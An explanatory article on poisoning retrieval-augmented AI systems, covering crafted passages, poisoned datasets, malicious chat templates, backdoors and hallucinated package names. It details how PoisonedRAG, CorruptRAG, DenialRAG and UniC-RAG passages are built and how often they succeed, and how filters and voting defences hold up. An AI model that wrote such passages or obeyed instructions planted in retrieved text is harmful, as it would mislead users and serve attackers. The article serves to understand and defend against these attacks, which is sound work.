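# How attackers prepare content against AI systems that retrieve: crafted passages, poisoned datasets and registered hallucinations

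## How AI systems take in outside content, and what an attacker prepares beforehand

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question, and a language model answers using those passages as well as what it learned in training. A research team at Facebook (now Meta) introduced it in 2020. A model's training data stops at some date and leaves out a company's private files, so a model asked about later events or those files may give a plausible but wrong answer, called a hallucination. With RAG, the operator can update a store of documents without changing the model. Support chatbots, office assistants that read company email and chatbots with web search all use some version of RAG.

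Anyone who can add text to the store a system retrieves from can try to steer its answers without touching the model. Attackers, and researchers acting as attackers, have written passages for such systems to retrieve, published altered datasets for developers to train on, and registered software packages under names that models had made up. Academic work on the subject leans towards offence. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 152 papers and put data poisoning at 28.4% of the literature on RAG security. The largest group of defensive papers, on general defence frameworks, made up 14.9%.

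### One document's way through the system

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a support assistant that searches its help pages, product manuals and public customer forum. Someone posts a message in the forum about returning laptops.

A crawler copies the post along with everything else on the forum. Software then cuts the text into passages, or chunks. Mu and colleagues explain that long chunks blur the main point and short ones break up the meaning. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The system stores the vectors, each with a pointer back to its text, in a searchable index before anyone asks a question, and later fetches passages from it.

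Then a customer wants to know how long she has to return a laptop. The retriever, the component that scores stored passages against a question, embeds her question in the same way and compares it with the stored vectors. A common score is cosine similarity,

s(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

where q is the vector of the question and p the vector of a passage. Some systems use the plain dot product or the Euclidean distance instead. For vectors of length 1 all three give the same ranking, because then ‖q − p‖² = 2 − 2(q · p). A second model, the reranker, often goes over the leading candidates more finely and reorders them. The k best passages, known as the top-k, go forward, and k is usually a small number such as five. Software pastes them into a prompt together with the customer's question, and the model writes its answer from that.

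The score measures how similar a passage is to the question. No step in this chain checks whether the passage is true or who wrote it. A forum post that opens with the customer's question almost word for word may well outrank the official returns policy if the policy starts with a page of definitions. A planted passage (a text that an attacker has written and placed where a retriever can return it) only has to score higher than the k-th best passage for one question. An index of ten million passages protects that question no better than an index of ten thousand if the extra passages are about other topics.

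According to Mu and colleagues, the attacker's text must meet two conditions. It must be close enough to the target question, the one for which the attacker has chosen an answer, to land in the top-k. Once in the prompt, it must also be misleading enough to override what the model learned in training. PoisonedRAG, an attack presented at USENIX Security in 2025, was built around these two conditions.

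In the invented case, an outsider needs only a free forum account. In other systems, outsiders can add text through web pages, wikis, inbound email, shared documents and support tickets. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, emphasizes attacks in which someone first gains write access to an internal store through stolen credentials, an over-privileged service account or an insider. Ordinary intrusion monitoring may detect such an attack. This describes a closed store well but does not fit the forum, where the operator's own crawler collects the text and no intrusion takes place. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, allows for both routes.

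The later stages are harder to reach directly, since an outsider cannot normally edit the vectors or the prompt template, but the wording of the post still reaches the model. MITRE ATLAS lists a technique called False RAG Entry Injection, in which text inside one ordinary document imitates a separate retrieved document. The model then treats part of a forum post as a second source, possibly with a title, author and date chosen by the attacker. Agents, which are models that call tools and act on the results, give attackers another way in, because whatever a tool returns can go straight into the prompt without passing through an index. This includes tools on MCP servers, which are programs that give a model tools and data through the Model Context Protocol.

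### Three places where the content ends up: weights, context, code

The forum post does its damage through the prompt, or context. Published content can also enter a model's weights during training, or run as a program on the machine that opens it. A poisoned dataset is a published dataset that someone has altered to harm whoever trains on it, indexes it or loads it. A single one could in principle cause harm by all three routes, depending on what its user does with it. The routes differ greatly in how long the harm lasts and what clean-up involves.

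Poisoned content has its most lasting effect when a model is trained on it. The model may acquire a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. MITRE ATLAS notes in its entry on training data poisoning that this behaviour can persist after the data is no longer accessible, so taking the dataset offline protects only developers who have not yet trained on it. The remedy that works is retraining on data known to be clean, which is expensive. Cheaper repairs have a poor record. Vectra AI's guide cites a 2024 preprint in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training even made some models better at recognising their triggers, which hid the behaviour further. The developer may also not know that the model needs repair. In a *Nature Medicine* study described in the same guide, models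 that had learned from planted medical misinformation matched clean models on standard benchmarks.

A planted passage doesn't change the model's weights. It works only while it stays in the index and ranks in the top-k, and it affects every user who asks something close enough to the target question. Deleting it should remove its influence from the next answer, but deletion can fail in several ways. If the source page is still up, the next crawl may bring the passage back. A false document nested inside a real one has no entry of its own to delete. And if the passage contained instructions and the assistant has a memory feature, the attacker's text may already be in the user's stored memories, and it will then carry over into later conversations even after the passage is gone from the index.

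Vectra AI distinguishes prompt injection, whose effect typically ends with the session, from poisoning, whose effect lasts until somebody cleans the data or retrains the model. This distinction holds for an instruction that an attacker types into a chat. An instruction stored in an index has features of both, because its effect may end with one conversation but starts again in the next session that retrieves the passage.

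Loading differs from both in that the language model need not be involved. Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can contain calls that run when a program opens the file. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on a processing worker at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public, according to the company's disclosure as quoted by Vectra AI. Such code can finish in seconds. It can also run before a load fails, as with the model files MITRE ATLAS describes, which attackers deliberately corrupt so that scanners cannot read them. Deleting the file does not undo what the code did, such as copying credentials or installing another program. The operator has to rebuild the machine, change the credentials and close the path by which the file got to run, as after any break-in.

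A model file can include a chat template, code that assembles each prompt before the model processes it. An attacker who alters the template can insert instructions into every request without changing the weights. This requires no software flaw, because the runtime is using the template as intended. MITRE ATLAS gave this technique its own entry on 31 July 2026. The remedy is to replace the package, since inspecting or retraining the weights would neither reveal nor remove the altered template.

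### Resource development, and the order of work

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS as a counterpart to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics and, by Vectra AI's count, 101 techniques, up from 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025.

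MITRE ATLAS lists Resource Development as its second tactic, between Reconnaissance and Initial Access. It defines the tactic as trying to create, buy or steal resources that can support operations, such as AI artifacts, infrastructure, accounts or capabilities. To attack a RAG system, the attacker mostly needs text that contains a payload (the part meant to change what the system says or does) and an account to publish it from.

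The entries below appear in the order in which an attacker would plausibly do the work, with their labels in the July 2026 release. (The full identifiers carry a prefix, as in AML.T0070.)

| What the attacker does | ATLAS entry | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds out which sources a system indexes | T0064 Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated |
| Collects names that models invent | T0062 Discover LLM Hallucinations | Discovery | Demonstrated |
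| Writes instructions that get past a model's defences | T0065 LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development | Realized |
| Writes text that a retriever will return | T0066 Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
| Publishes a dataset, model or agent tool | T0115 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Resource Development | Realized |
| Registers an invented name | T0060 Publish Hallucinated Entities | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
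| Gets text into the index | T0070 RAG Poisoning | Persistence | Demonstrated |

The catalogue sorts techniques by purpose, not by when they happen, so the sequence is an inference from its descriptions. Some placements look odd on a timeline. Collecting hallucinated entities (packages, addresses or organisations that a model names although they do not exist) counts as Discovery, which normally means looking around after getting in. Yet anyone with a chatbot account can collect them long before there is a victim. RAG Poisoning counts as Persistence because the planted text remains and contaminates later conversations.

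Not every attacker needs all of these steps. An attacker can learn what a system indexes by reading its public documentation, or by asking it questions and noting which sources it cites, and then write a passage and place it. Someone who registers a hallucinated package name can skip the index, since the model directs victims to the package without the attacker's prompting. Different models have been shown to invent the same names, so a name collected from one may also work against users of another. Publishing a poisoned dataset is a separate approach that depends on a developer downloading it.

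The maturity labels arrived with the September 2025 release, and Cunningham (2026), who manages research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists a filter for them among the catalogue's later additions. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. Feasible means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The scale records the kind of evidence that exists, but not how often a technique is used or succeeds. By the wording of the definition, one real incident would be enough for the top label. Frequency figures seem to be missing elsewhere too. Vectra AI looked through several large industry surveys and Stanford's AI Index for 2026 and found no figure for how often data poisoning happens.

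A parent entry can also have a different label from some of its sub-entries. T0115 is Realized, as are its sub-entries for models (T0115.001) and agent tools (T0115.002), but its sub-entry for poisoned datasets (T0115.000) is only Demonstrated. Training Data Poisoning (T0020) can still be Realized because an attacker can corrupt training data without publishing a dataset, for instance by manipulating the feedback from which a system learns. T0115.000 covers only datasets meant for training or fine-tuning. A file that runs code when loaded belongs under Unsafe AI Artifacts (T0011.000), which is Realized.

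Older material lists poisoned datasets as T0019. The July 2026 release no longer includes that entry in its list of techniques or its links between techniques and tactics, and the replacement has a creation date of 31 July 2026. Vectra AI reports that MITRE retired T0019, T0058 (poisoned models) and T0104 (poisoned agent tools) that day and merged them into T0115. MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, still listed *Publish Poisoned Datasets* as T0019 on 24 August 2026, and it also keeps T0058 for *Publish Poisoned Models*.

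The catalogue lists fewer mitigations for a poisoned index than for poisoned training data. In Vectra AI's crosswalk of the same release, Training Data Poisoning has seven mitigations, including a record of dataset provenance (who wrote a piece of content, where it came from and what changed it). RAG Poisoning has two, guardrails on the model and red-teaming. It does not include provenance, although an operator needs that record to find and delete a planted passage.

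### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Suppose two people plant posts in the retailer's forum. The first falsely claims that the shop accepts laptop returns for 90 days. The second tells the assistant to send everyone who asks about returns to a certain phone number. The second post is an indirect prompt injection. It hides instructions in content that the system fetches, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. Here the attacker never talks to the system, and a customer triggers the attack by asking about returns.

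The trick works because the operator's instructions, the customer's question and the fetched passages all reach the model as text in one context. Developers mark off the fetched passages with delimiters, but these are also text. MITRE ATLAS has an entry for attackers who find out which delimiters a system uses so they can confuse it later.

The first post contains no instruction. When the assistant repeats the 90 days, it is answering from the passage it fetched, as its designers intended. A filter that screens for commands will therefore not flag the post. To reject it, the system needs some other ground, such as a conflicting source, a record of who wrote the text, or a rule that forum posts never outrank policy pages. The false claim can also be visible to human readers, and the assistant may even cite it accurately. An injection is more likely to need hiding from them, for instance in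 text the colour of the background, in hidden HTML or in file metadata.

Instructions, however, can do more than false statements. An attacker can use them to tell an agent to look up a file or send a message, whereas a false statement has an effect only if someone believes the answer or an agent acts on it.

Sources differ on whether data poisoning includes injected instructions. Mu and colleagues separate data poisoning from what they call indirect attacks, in which external data carries a prompt injection or a jailbreak to the model. In ATLAS, T0070 covers both false information and injected instructions, so a reader cannot tell from the number alone which of the two an attacker planted. Indirect injection also has its own entry, T0051.001, labelled Demonstrated. MITRE D3FEND's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, which reproduces the ATLAS text, likewise covers crafted content both with and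 without a prompt injection. Combining an injection with crafted content makes sense for an attacker, because an instruction to an assistant does not resemble a question about laptops and might never be retrieved without some ordinary sentences about returns around it.

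## Passages written to answer one chosen question: PoisonedRAG and its successors

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for writing texts like the false forum post about 90-day laptop returns, and reports how often it succeeds. The attacker picks a set of target questions and a wrong answer for each. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the wrong answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few texts per question to the index, but cannot read what is already there, query the language model or see its parameters.

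### Two conditions and two parts

Zou and colleagues state the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. Let Q₁ to Q_M be the target questions, R₁ to R_M the chosen answers, D the clean index and Γ the set of planted texts. The attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ].

The bracket equals 1 if the model answers Rᵢ when given question Qᵢ and the k passages the retriever returns from the poisoned index, and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

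An attacker in this position can't solve the problem directly, because the usual methods, which adjust a text step by step to raise its success, need the model's parameters, and the makers of GPT-4 and similar models don't release them. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with the two conditions already described, reaching the top-k (the retrieval condition) and swaying the answer (the generation condition). A text meets the generation condition if the model gives the chosen answer with that text as its only context. This only approximates the attacker's goal, because the text will often share the context with clean passages, and a text that produces the chosen answer on its own may fail beside four others.

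The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the target question gets a very high similarity score but contains no answer. The retriever returned such texts every time, and they succeeded on 3% of questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark of questions that Wikipedia can answer. False statements without the question had the opposite problem on NQ. Only about half of them reached the top 5, and the success rate was 69%. (On HotpotQA, another benchmark, nearly all of them got in anyway and the attack succeeded on every question, so the repeated question isn't always necessary.)

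Each planted text therefore has two parts. One part, about 30 words long, states the false answer in the style of a news item or an encyclopedia entry. The attacker has a language model write it, then asks a model the target question with that text as the only context, and requests a rewrite if the model doesn't give the false answer. This took between one and three queries per text on average. The other part is meant to get the text retrieved.

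In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and copies the target question word for word at the start of the passage, on the reasoning that nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is plausible when an operator uses a publicly available retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. The attacker then uses an existing method, HotFlip, to swap words in the first part of the passage and raise the similarity score further. The result is near-gibberish followed by a readable false statement, and it takes about 26 seconds to make, compared with almost no time for pasting in the question.

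The extra knowledge helped the attacker little. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, both versions succeeded on 97% of the NQ questions, while on HotpotQA the white-box version succeeded on 94% and the black-box version on 99%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the white-box version's word swaps garble the meaning a little, and that the plain question in the black-box version also helps persuade the model.

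### Five texts among millions

The main experiments used three indexes: NQ with 2.7 million texts, HotpotQA with 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO with 8.8 million from web documents. For each index, the researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers, such as when the iPhone SE came out, and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each question. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages.

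In the black-box version with PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions for NQ, 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS-MARCO. Across all eight models tested, including GPT-4 and several small open models, black-box success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Switching among three retrievers made little difference, and success was still 94% or higher with a much larger index of 21 million passages from a full copy of Wikipedia. Of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, 0.3% retrieved a planted text and none got a different answer because of it, so an operator who spot-checks the system with random questions would be unlikely to notice anything.

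More elaborate systems resisted somewhat better. Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that assess retrieved passages before relying on them, lowered the attack's success rate to between 73% and 87%. An agent that decided what to search for gave the attacker's answer on 72% of NQ questions and 52% of MS-MARCO questions.

### Five planted passages against one

The number of planted texts matters because they compete with clean passages for a fixed number of places. Suppose the retailer's real return period is 30 days, and a customer asks how long she has to return a laptop. The system keeps five passages. All scores here are invented.

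| Passage | Similarity score | In the top 5 with one planted passage? | In the top 5 with five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted post 1: 90 days | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Planted posts 2 to 5: 90 days | 0.87 to 0.84 | Not posted | Yes |
| Returns policy: 30 days | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| Help page: 30 days | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| Warranty terms | 0.66 | Yes | No |
| Forum thread about tablets | 0.63 | Yes | No |
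| Laptop manual | 0.60 | No | No |

With five planted posts, the returns policy ranks sixth and the model never sees it. All five passages it reads give the return period as 90 days, and none mentions 30. Training is unlikely to help, because a model would not have learned one shop's return period. With a single planted post, one of the five passages gives 90 days, two give 30, and two don't answer the question.

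The attacker also needs a lower score in the second case. A lone planted passage only has to beat the fifth-best clean one, at 0.60. For planted passages to take all five places, the lowest-scoring of them has to beat the best clean one, at 0.74. In general, m planted passages all reach the top k if the lowest-scoring of them beats the clean passage ranked k − m + 1.

Zou and colleagues found that the black-box attack succeeded on 48% of NQ questions when one of the five retrieved passages was planted. The success rate rose to 76% with two planted passages, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Retrieving more passages weakens the attack, but slowly. When the system retrieved 50 passages and the attacker had planted five, the attack still worked on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

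### Making one passage enough

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that five planted texts per question are too many. They say PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer, which takes more resources and makes the attack easier to detect. They also used GPT-4o-mini to judge the relevance of the top five passages that an unpoisoned system retrieved for each of 50 NQ questions. For most questions, fewer than three were relevant.

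"Only" is too strong, given that PoisonedRAG achieved 48% with one planted text among five. The count also helps explain that figure. If few of the clean passages answer the question, fewer than four offer an answer that competes with the planted one.

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question. The text keeps the two-part structure and starts with the target question, but then it names the correct answer, calls it outdated, and says that the latest data support the attacker's answer. This is meant to exploit language models' tendency to trust recent information. The attacker must know the correct answer, which Zhang and colleagues consider only a minor difficulty because anyone can ask the system the question before the attack.

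A text assembled this way has little effect on answers to questions other than the one it was written for. If it claims that we live in the 19th century, a system may repeat that when asked which century it is, but still answer "no" when asked whether it is the 19th century. In a second version, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the text as connected prose so that the false claim also affects answers to related questions.

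AuthChain, another single-passage attack from 2025, backs the false answer with invented experts or institutions. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) returns to arguing against the correct answer, at more length. Its attacker can add one document of at most 100 words and has no access to the retriever, the model or the rest of the index, but must know the question and its correct answer. A language model picks out the important names and terms in the question, then writes a passage that includes them, states the false answer, explains the correct answer away as a common mistake, and closes with an appeal to official records. In the paper's example, season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes. The passage gives the number as 24 and attributes the lower figure to older summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

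A poisoned passage that mentions the correct answer might remind the model of what it learned in training. One PoisonedRAG text said that chemists typically call a certain ion acetate before claiming that its name was now sulfate, and GPT-3.5 answered acetate. Passages seem to do better when they explain that the correct answer is wrong. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed this denial from their passages, success fell by 17 percentage points on average over three benchmarks and four models. Keeping the denial but not naming the correct answer lowered it by about 9 points, and moving the denial to the end lowered it by 12. CorruptRAG's basic template already names the correct answer and dismisses it, though Zhurekbay and colleagues present their approach as a break with earlier attacks, which they say avoid the correct answer or treat it only indirectly.

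### What happens on newer models

GPT-4 was among the strongest models in the 2024 PoisonedRAG results. Zhurekbay and colleagues reran the single-passage attacks on eight mostly newer models, using 100 questions from each of the same three benchmarks and retrieving five passages per question. They sorted the models into a cheaper group (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) and a frontier group (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash). For comparison, they also tested a direct injection, which tells the model what to answer.

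| Attack, one passage each | How the passage works | Success, cheaper models | Success, frontier models | GPT-5.5 on NQ / HotpotQA / MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | States the false answer | 55% | 43% | 46 / 46 / 30% |
| AuthChain | Cites invented authorities | 74% | 49% | 38 / 47 / 29% |
| Direct injection | Gives an instruction | 78% | 58% | 54 / 57 / 53% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Calls the correct answer outdated | 77% | 65% | 76 / 91 / 69% |
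| DenialRAG | Explains the correct answer away | 84% | 53% | 44 / 44 / 31% |

Every attack does worse on the frontier group, though none comes close to failing. DenialRAG loses the most, about 30 points, while CorruptRAG loses 12 and is by far the most effective attack on GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that DenialRAG gives a strong model a definite claim to check against its own knowledge, whereas CorruptRAG says a fact has changed, and a model cannot tell from memory whether that happened after its training. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it directly. If it is right, CorruptRAG is hard to defend against because it imitates the kind of correction operators use RAG to provide, in which newer documents update what the model learned earlier.

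Newer models do not always resist a given type of passage better than older ones. DenialRAG succeeded on 52% of questions with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-5.2 and 40% with GPT-5.5. The direct injection worked on GPT-5.2 in 91% to 99% of cases, far more often than on the older GPT-4o. None of the five defences in the same study, which included the filter TrustRAG and the voting scheme RobustRAG, stopped every attack on every model.

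One team reran all the attacks, including its competitors', and measured the success rates given here for AuthChain and CorruptRAG. Favouritism seems unlikely to explain the ranking, since the team's own attack does clearly worse than CorruptRAG on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The eight models come from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, so the comparison doesn't cover models from Google or Anthropic. It also omits the five-text version of PoisonedRAG, so the drop from over 90% in 2024 to between 30% and 46% on GPT-5.5 may be due to the newer model, the four fewer planted texts, or both.

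### One hundred texts for many questions

All of these attacks need at least one text per question. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make each text work for many questions. Two of them had also worked on PoisonedRAG, and the new attack keeps its division of a text into a part for retrieval and a part for persuasion.

The method first sorts the target questions into groups with similar embeddings, one group per planted text. HotFlip then tunes the first part of each text to raise its average similarity to all the questions in its group. The groups need to be about equal in size. K-means, a standard clustering method, produced two groups with more than 25 questions each, and the texts for those groups succeeded on only 52% of their questions.

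UniC-RAG can target several questions with one text, but the attacker needs the retriever's parameters to tune that text, and every question gets the same outcome. By default, the second part of each text is a prompt injection that makes the model show a malicious link, refuse to answer or output a harmful command. As tested, UniC-RAG could not plant a separate false answer for each question, so it is an alternative to PoisonedRAG only for attackers who don't care what the user asks.

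The main experiments used 100 planted texts to target 500 questions in indexes of 3.7 million to 47.8 million texts. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers in most of them. On average, the retriever returned at least one planted text for 93% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 81%. With five retrieved passages, success with the malicious link ranged from 68% on a full copy of Wikipedia to 91% on HotpotQA. Success with harmful commands was lower, at 46% to 57% on HotpotQA. Geng and colleagues also report over 90% success for sets as large as 2,000 questions. That figure may not hold on other benchmarks, because their tests of how such settings affect the attack used HotpotQA by default, where the attack works best.

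PoisonedRAG, also limited to 100 texts, succeeded on 16% of the 500 NQ questions, close to the 20% maximum with one text per question. But with 500 texts, Jamming, an older attack that makes systems refuse to answer, succeeded on 97% of NQ questions, against 82% for UniC-RAG with 100. UniC-RAG needs fewer texts, but it does not make each question easier to attack. Its advantage over PoisonedRAG is that reading more passages does not dilute its effect. Its texts all serve the same goal, so a system that reads 50 passages is likely to pick up several of them, and on HotpotQA success stayed above 95%.

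### How realistic the threat is

In these experiments, the researchers put the planted texts into a benchmark index themselves, so they didn't have to get an edit past Wikipedia's volunteers or a web page into a search engine's results. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, which would be ample for a few questions if they included the right pages. Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a search engine still has to rank it.

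Direct insertion is also technically easier than adding text to an existing article. In the experiments, each planted text is a separate record that begins with the question. A sentence added to a real article would probably share a chunk with the surrounding text, which would make the chunk less similar to the question and might contradict the added sentence. A forum post or support ticket is closer to the experimental setup because the attacker writes the whole document.

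An attacker mostly needs to know the topic and guess roughly what people will ask. Customers will rarely use the exact wording the attacker expected, but the attack often still works. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, as a test of a defence, PoisonedRAG's success fell from 97% to 87% on NQ and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. In an audit of published defences, *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted the copied question from the front of PoisonedRAG's own passages, and the retriever still returned 93% of them. The effect of rephrasing varies among single-passage attacks. With GPT-4o-mini on MS-MARCO, Zhurekbay and colleagues found that it lowered DenialRAG's success from 84% to 65%, but CorruptRAG-AK's only from 74% to 70%.

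Most of the figures for PoisonedRAG and DenialRAG rest on only 100 questions per benchmark, and Kumar and Sahaym found the same number in 11 of the 21 defence evaluations they surveyed. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%, and a rate of 97% has one of about 92% to 99%. The results are solid evidence that these attacks often work, but a lead of two points, such as DenialRAG's 89% over AuthChain's 87% on NQ with Mistral-7B, means little.

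The choice of questions also affects the rates. Without any attack, the system in the PoisonedRAG experiments answered 70% of the NQ questions correctly, so in up to 30 of the 100 cases the attacker was replacing an answer that was already wrong or missing. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the clean system got right. That makes their test stricter and is another reason not to compare the two sets of rates directly.

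Both teams count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. Zou and colleagues checked this rule by hand and found modest errors in both directions. For GPT-4 on NQ, the black-box success rate fell from 97% to 92% when scored by hand. In one case GPT-4 had said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours, and the automatic rule counted this as a success. The rule is less reliable for passages that discuss both answers. A model that reads the *Chicago Fire* passage and replies that one source claims 24 episodes but the correct number is 23 would also count as fooled, so some of the successes on newer models may be answers that reject the false claim.

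The benchmarks may understate the danger because their questions concern public facts that often appear in a model's training data. That training gives the model some protection against passages that contradict those facts. It has no such protection on questions about a shop's return period, a small company's finances or last week's software release, which are the questions where people most need retrieval.

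## Filters and voting schemes against planted passages, and how they were tested

Most published defences try to keep planted passages out of the prompt or to stop the model from relying on them. Some score each retrieved passage on its own and drop the suspicious ones. TrustRAG compares the passages with one another and then with the model's internal knowledge. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then counts the answers. The developers of these defences report good, often very good, results. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that some of these results depend on how the developers built their tests and counted successes.

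### Filters that score one passage at a time

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a passage of n tokens (words or parts of words) it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high. To build a filter, the operator scores a sample of clean passages with a small model such as GPT-2, sets a threshold that 99% of them stay under, and drops any retrieved passage above it.

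This suits the near-gibberish of PoisonedRAG's white-box version, but the black-box passages are fluent and so harder to detect. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the perplexity of clean and planted texts and found considerable overlap, contrary to another team's claim that the two differ markedly. When Kumar and Sahaym ran a GPT-2 filter on PoisonedRAG's passages for NQ, it missed every one, with or without the copied question at the front. The same filter caught 94% of the passages they had generated from a template for a medical index. A filter's success on one set of planted texts is therefore weak evidence that it will catch texts by another writer.

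RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues (two other works share the name), tests each passage's perplexity (how unpredictable its text is) and its similarity to the user's question. It compares the perplexity of the passage's two halves, presumably because a copied question followed by a claim reads differently from continuous prose. It removes a passage if any of its scores falls in the range of the most extreme 2.5% of clean passages. Another filter, DRS, uses only the passages' vectors. It finds the directions in which clean passages hardly vary and removes any passage that deviates along them. DRS missed 70% to 85% of planted passages on the four indexes that Kumar and Sahaym tested.

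Kumar and Sahaym group FilterRAG with supervised filters, which learn from labelled examples. The detector RevPRAG checks the model's internal activations for signs of poisoning after the model has answered.

### TrustRAG: clusters first, then the model's memory

TrustRAG's first stage targets attacks that plant several passages per question. If an attacker has a language model write five passages that give the same false answer to the same question, the five will resemble one another. TrustRAG uses K-means to split the retrieved passages into two clusters by their vectors and looks for a suspiciously tight cluster. It then checks word overlap within that cluster using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The filter drops the whole cluster if the overlap is high, as it is among planted passages. If the overlap is low, the cluster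 may contain one planted passage and some clean ones, so the filter keeps it to avoid losing the clean text, and a lone planted passage often survives as a result.

In the second stage, the language model first writes what it can about the question without using the retrieved passages. It then receives this text along with the surviving passages, groups the statements that agree, and discards those that are irrelevant or in conflict. Finally, it compares the information it generated with the retrieved information and answers from whichever seems more reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that the whole procedure took a little over twice as long as ordinary RAG. With GPT-4o and one planted passage, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ from 39% to 4%.

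Much of this protection seems to come from the model's training. When all five retrieved passages were planted, Llama-3.1-8B with TrustRAG still answered 83% of NQ questions correctly, although no retrieved passage supported the right answer. Training can supply public facts, but not something like the retailer's return period. The second stage could also reject a genuine update because it conflicts with what the model learned earlier.

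### RobustRAG: one answer per passage, then a vote

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It separates the retrieved passages so that a false claim or instruction in one cannot affect how the model reads the others. In its simplest form, the model answers the question once per passage, seeing only that passage, and replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. The system then combines the answers.

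The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. Suppose again that the true return period is 30 days, the system retrieves five passages, and the clean ones rank in the same order as before: returns policy, help page, warranty terms, forum thread about tablets, laptop manual. Only the first two answer the question. The model answers "I don't know" from each of the others, which counts as no vote. Each planted post adds one vote for 90 days and pushes the lowest-ranked clean passage out of the top five.

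| Planted posts | Clean passages left in the top five | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy, help page, warranty, tablet thread | 2 | 1 | 30 days, guaranteed |
| 2 | Policy, help page, warranty | 2 | 2 | Tie, no guarantee |
| 3 | Policy, help page | 2 | 3 | 90 days |

The guarantee holds when the winning answer's lead among the remaining clean votes is greater than the number of planted passages. With one planted post, the lead is 2 − 0 = 2, which is greater than 1. The guarantee then holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can write anything, because the post gets only one vote.

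A misreading can break the guarantee without any more planted text. Suppose the model takes a 14-day period from the tablet thread and applies it to laptops. The clean votes are now two for 30 days and one for 14, a lead of 1. A planted post for 90 days would still lose, but one for 14 days would produce a tie. The guarantee also covers only the vote, so if most of the clean passages are out of date, it protects an outdated answer.

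Majority voting requires answers that match exactly, and a model may reply "Mount Everest" from one passage and "Everest is the highest" from another. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps those whose count reaches

μ = min(α · n, β),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings chosen by the operator. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone, without seeing any passage. A hidden instruction in a planted passage never reaches this last prompt as written.

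To certify a question, the system works out which keywords an attacker could control. Keywords with high enough counts survive whatever the attacker does, and planted passages cannot lift those with very low counts over the threshold, so the attacker controls only the ones in between. The system runs the model on every combination of these and certifies the question if all the resulting answers are correct. If there are too many combinations to try, it counts the question as uncertified.

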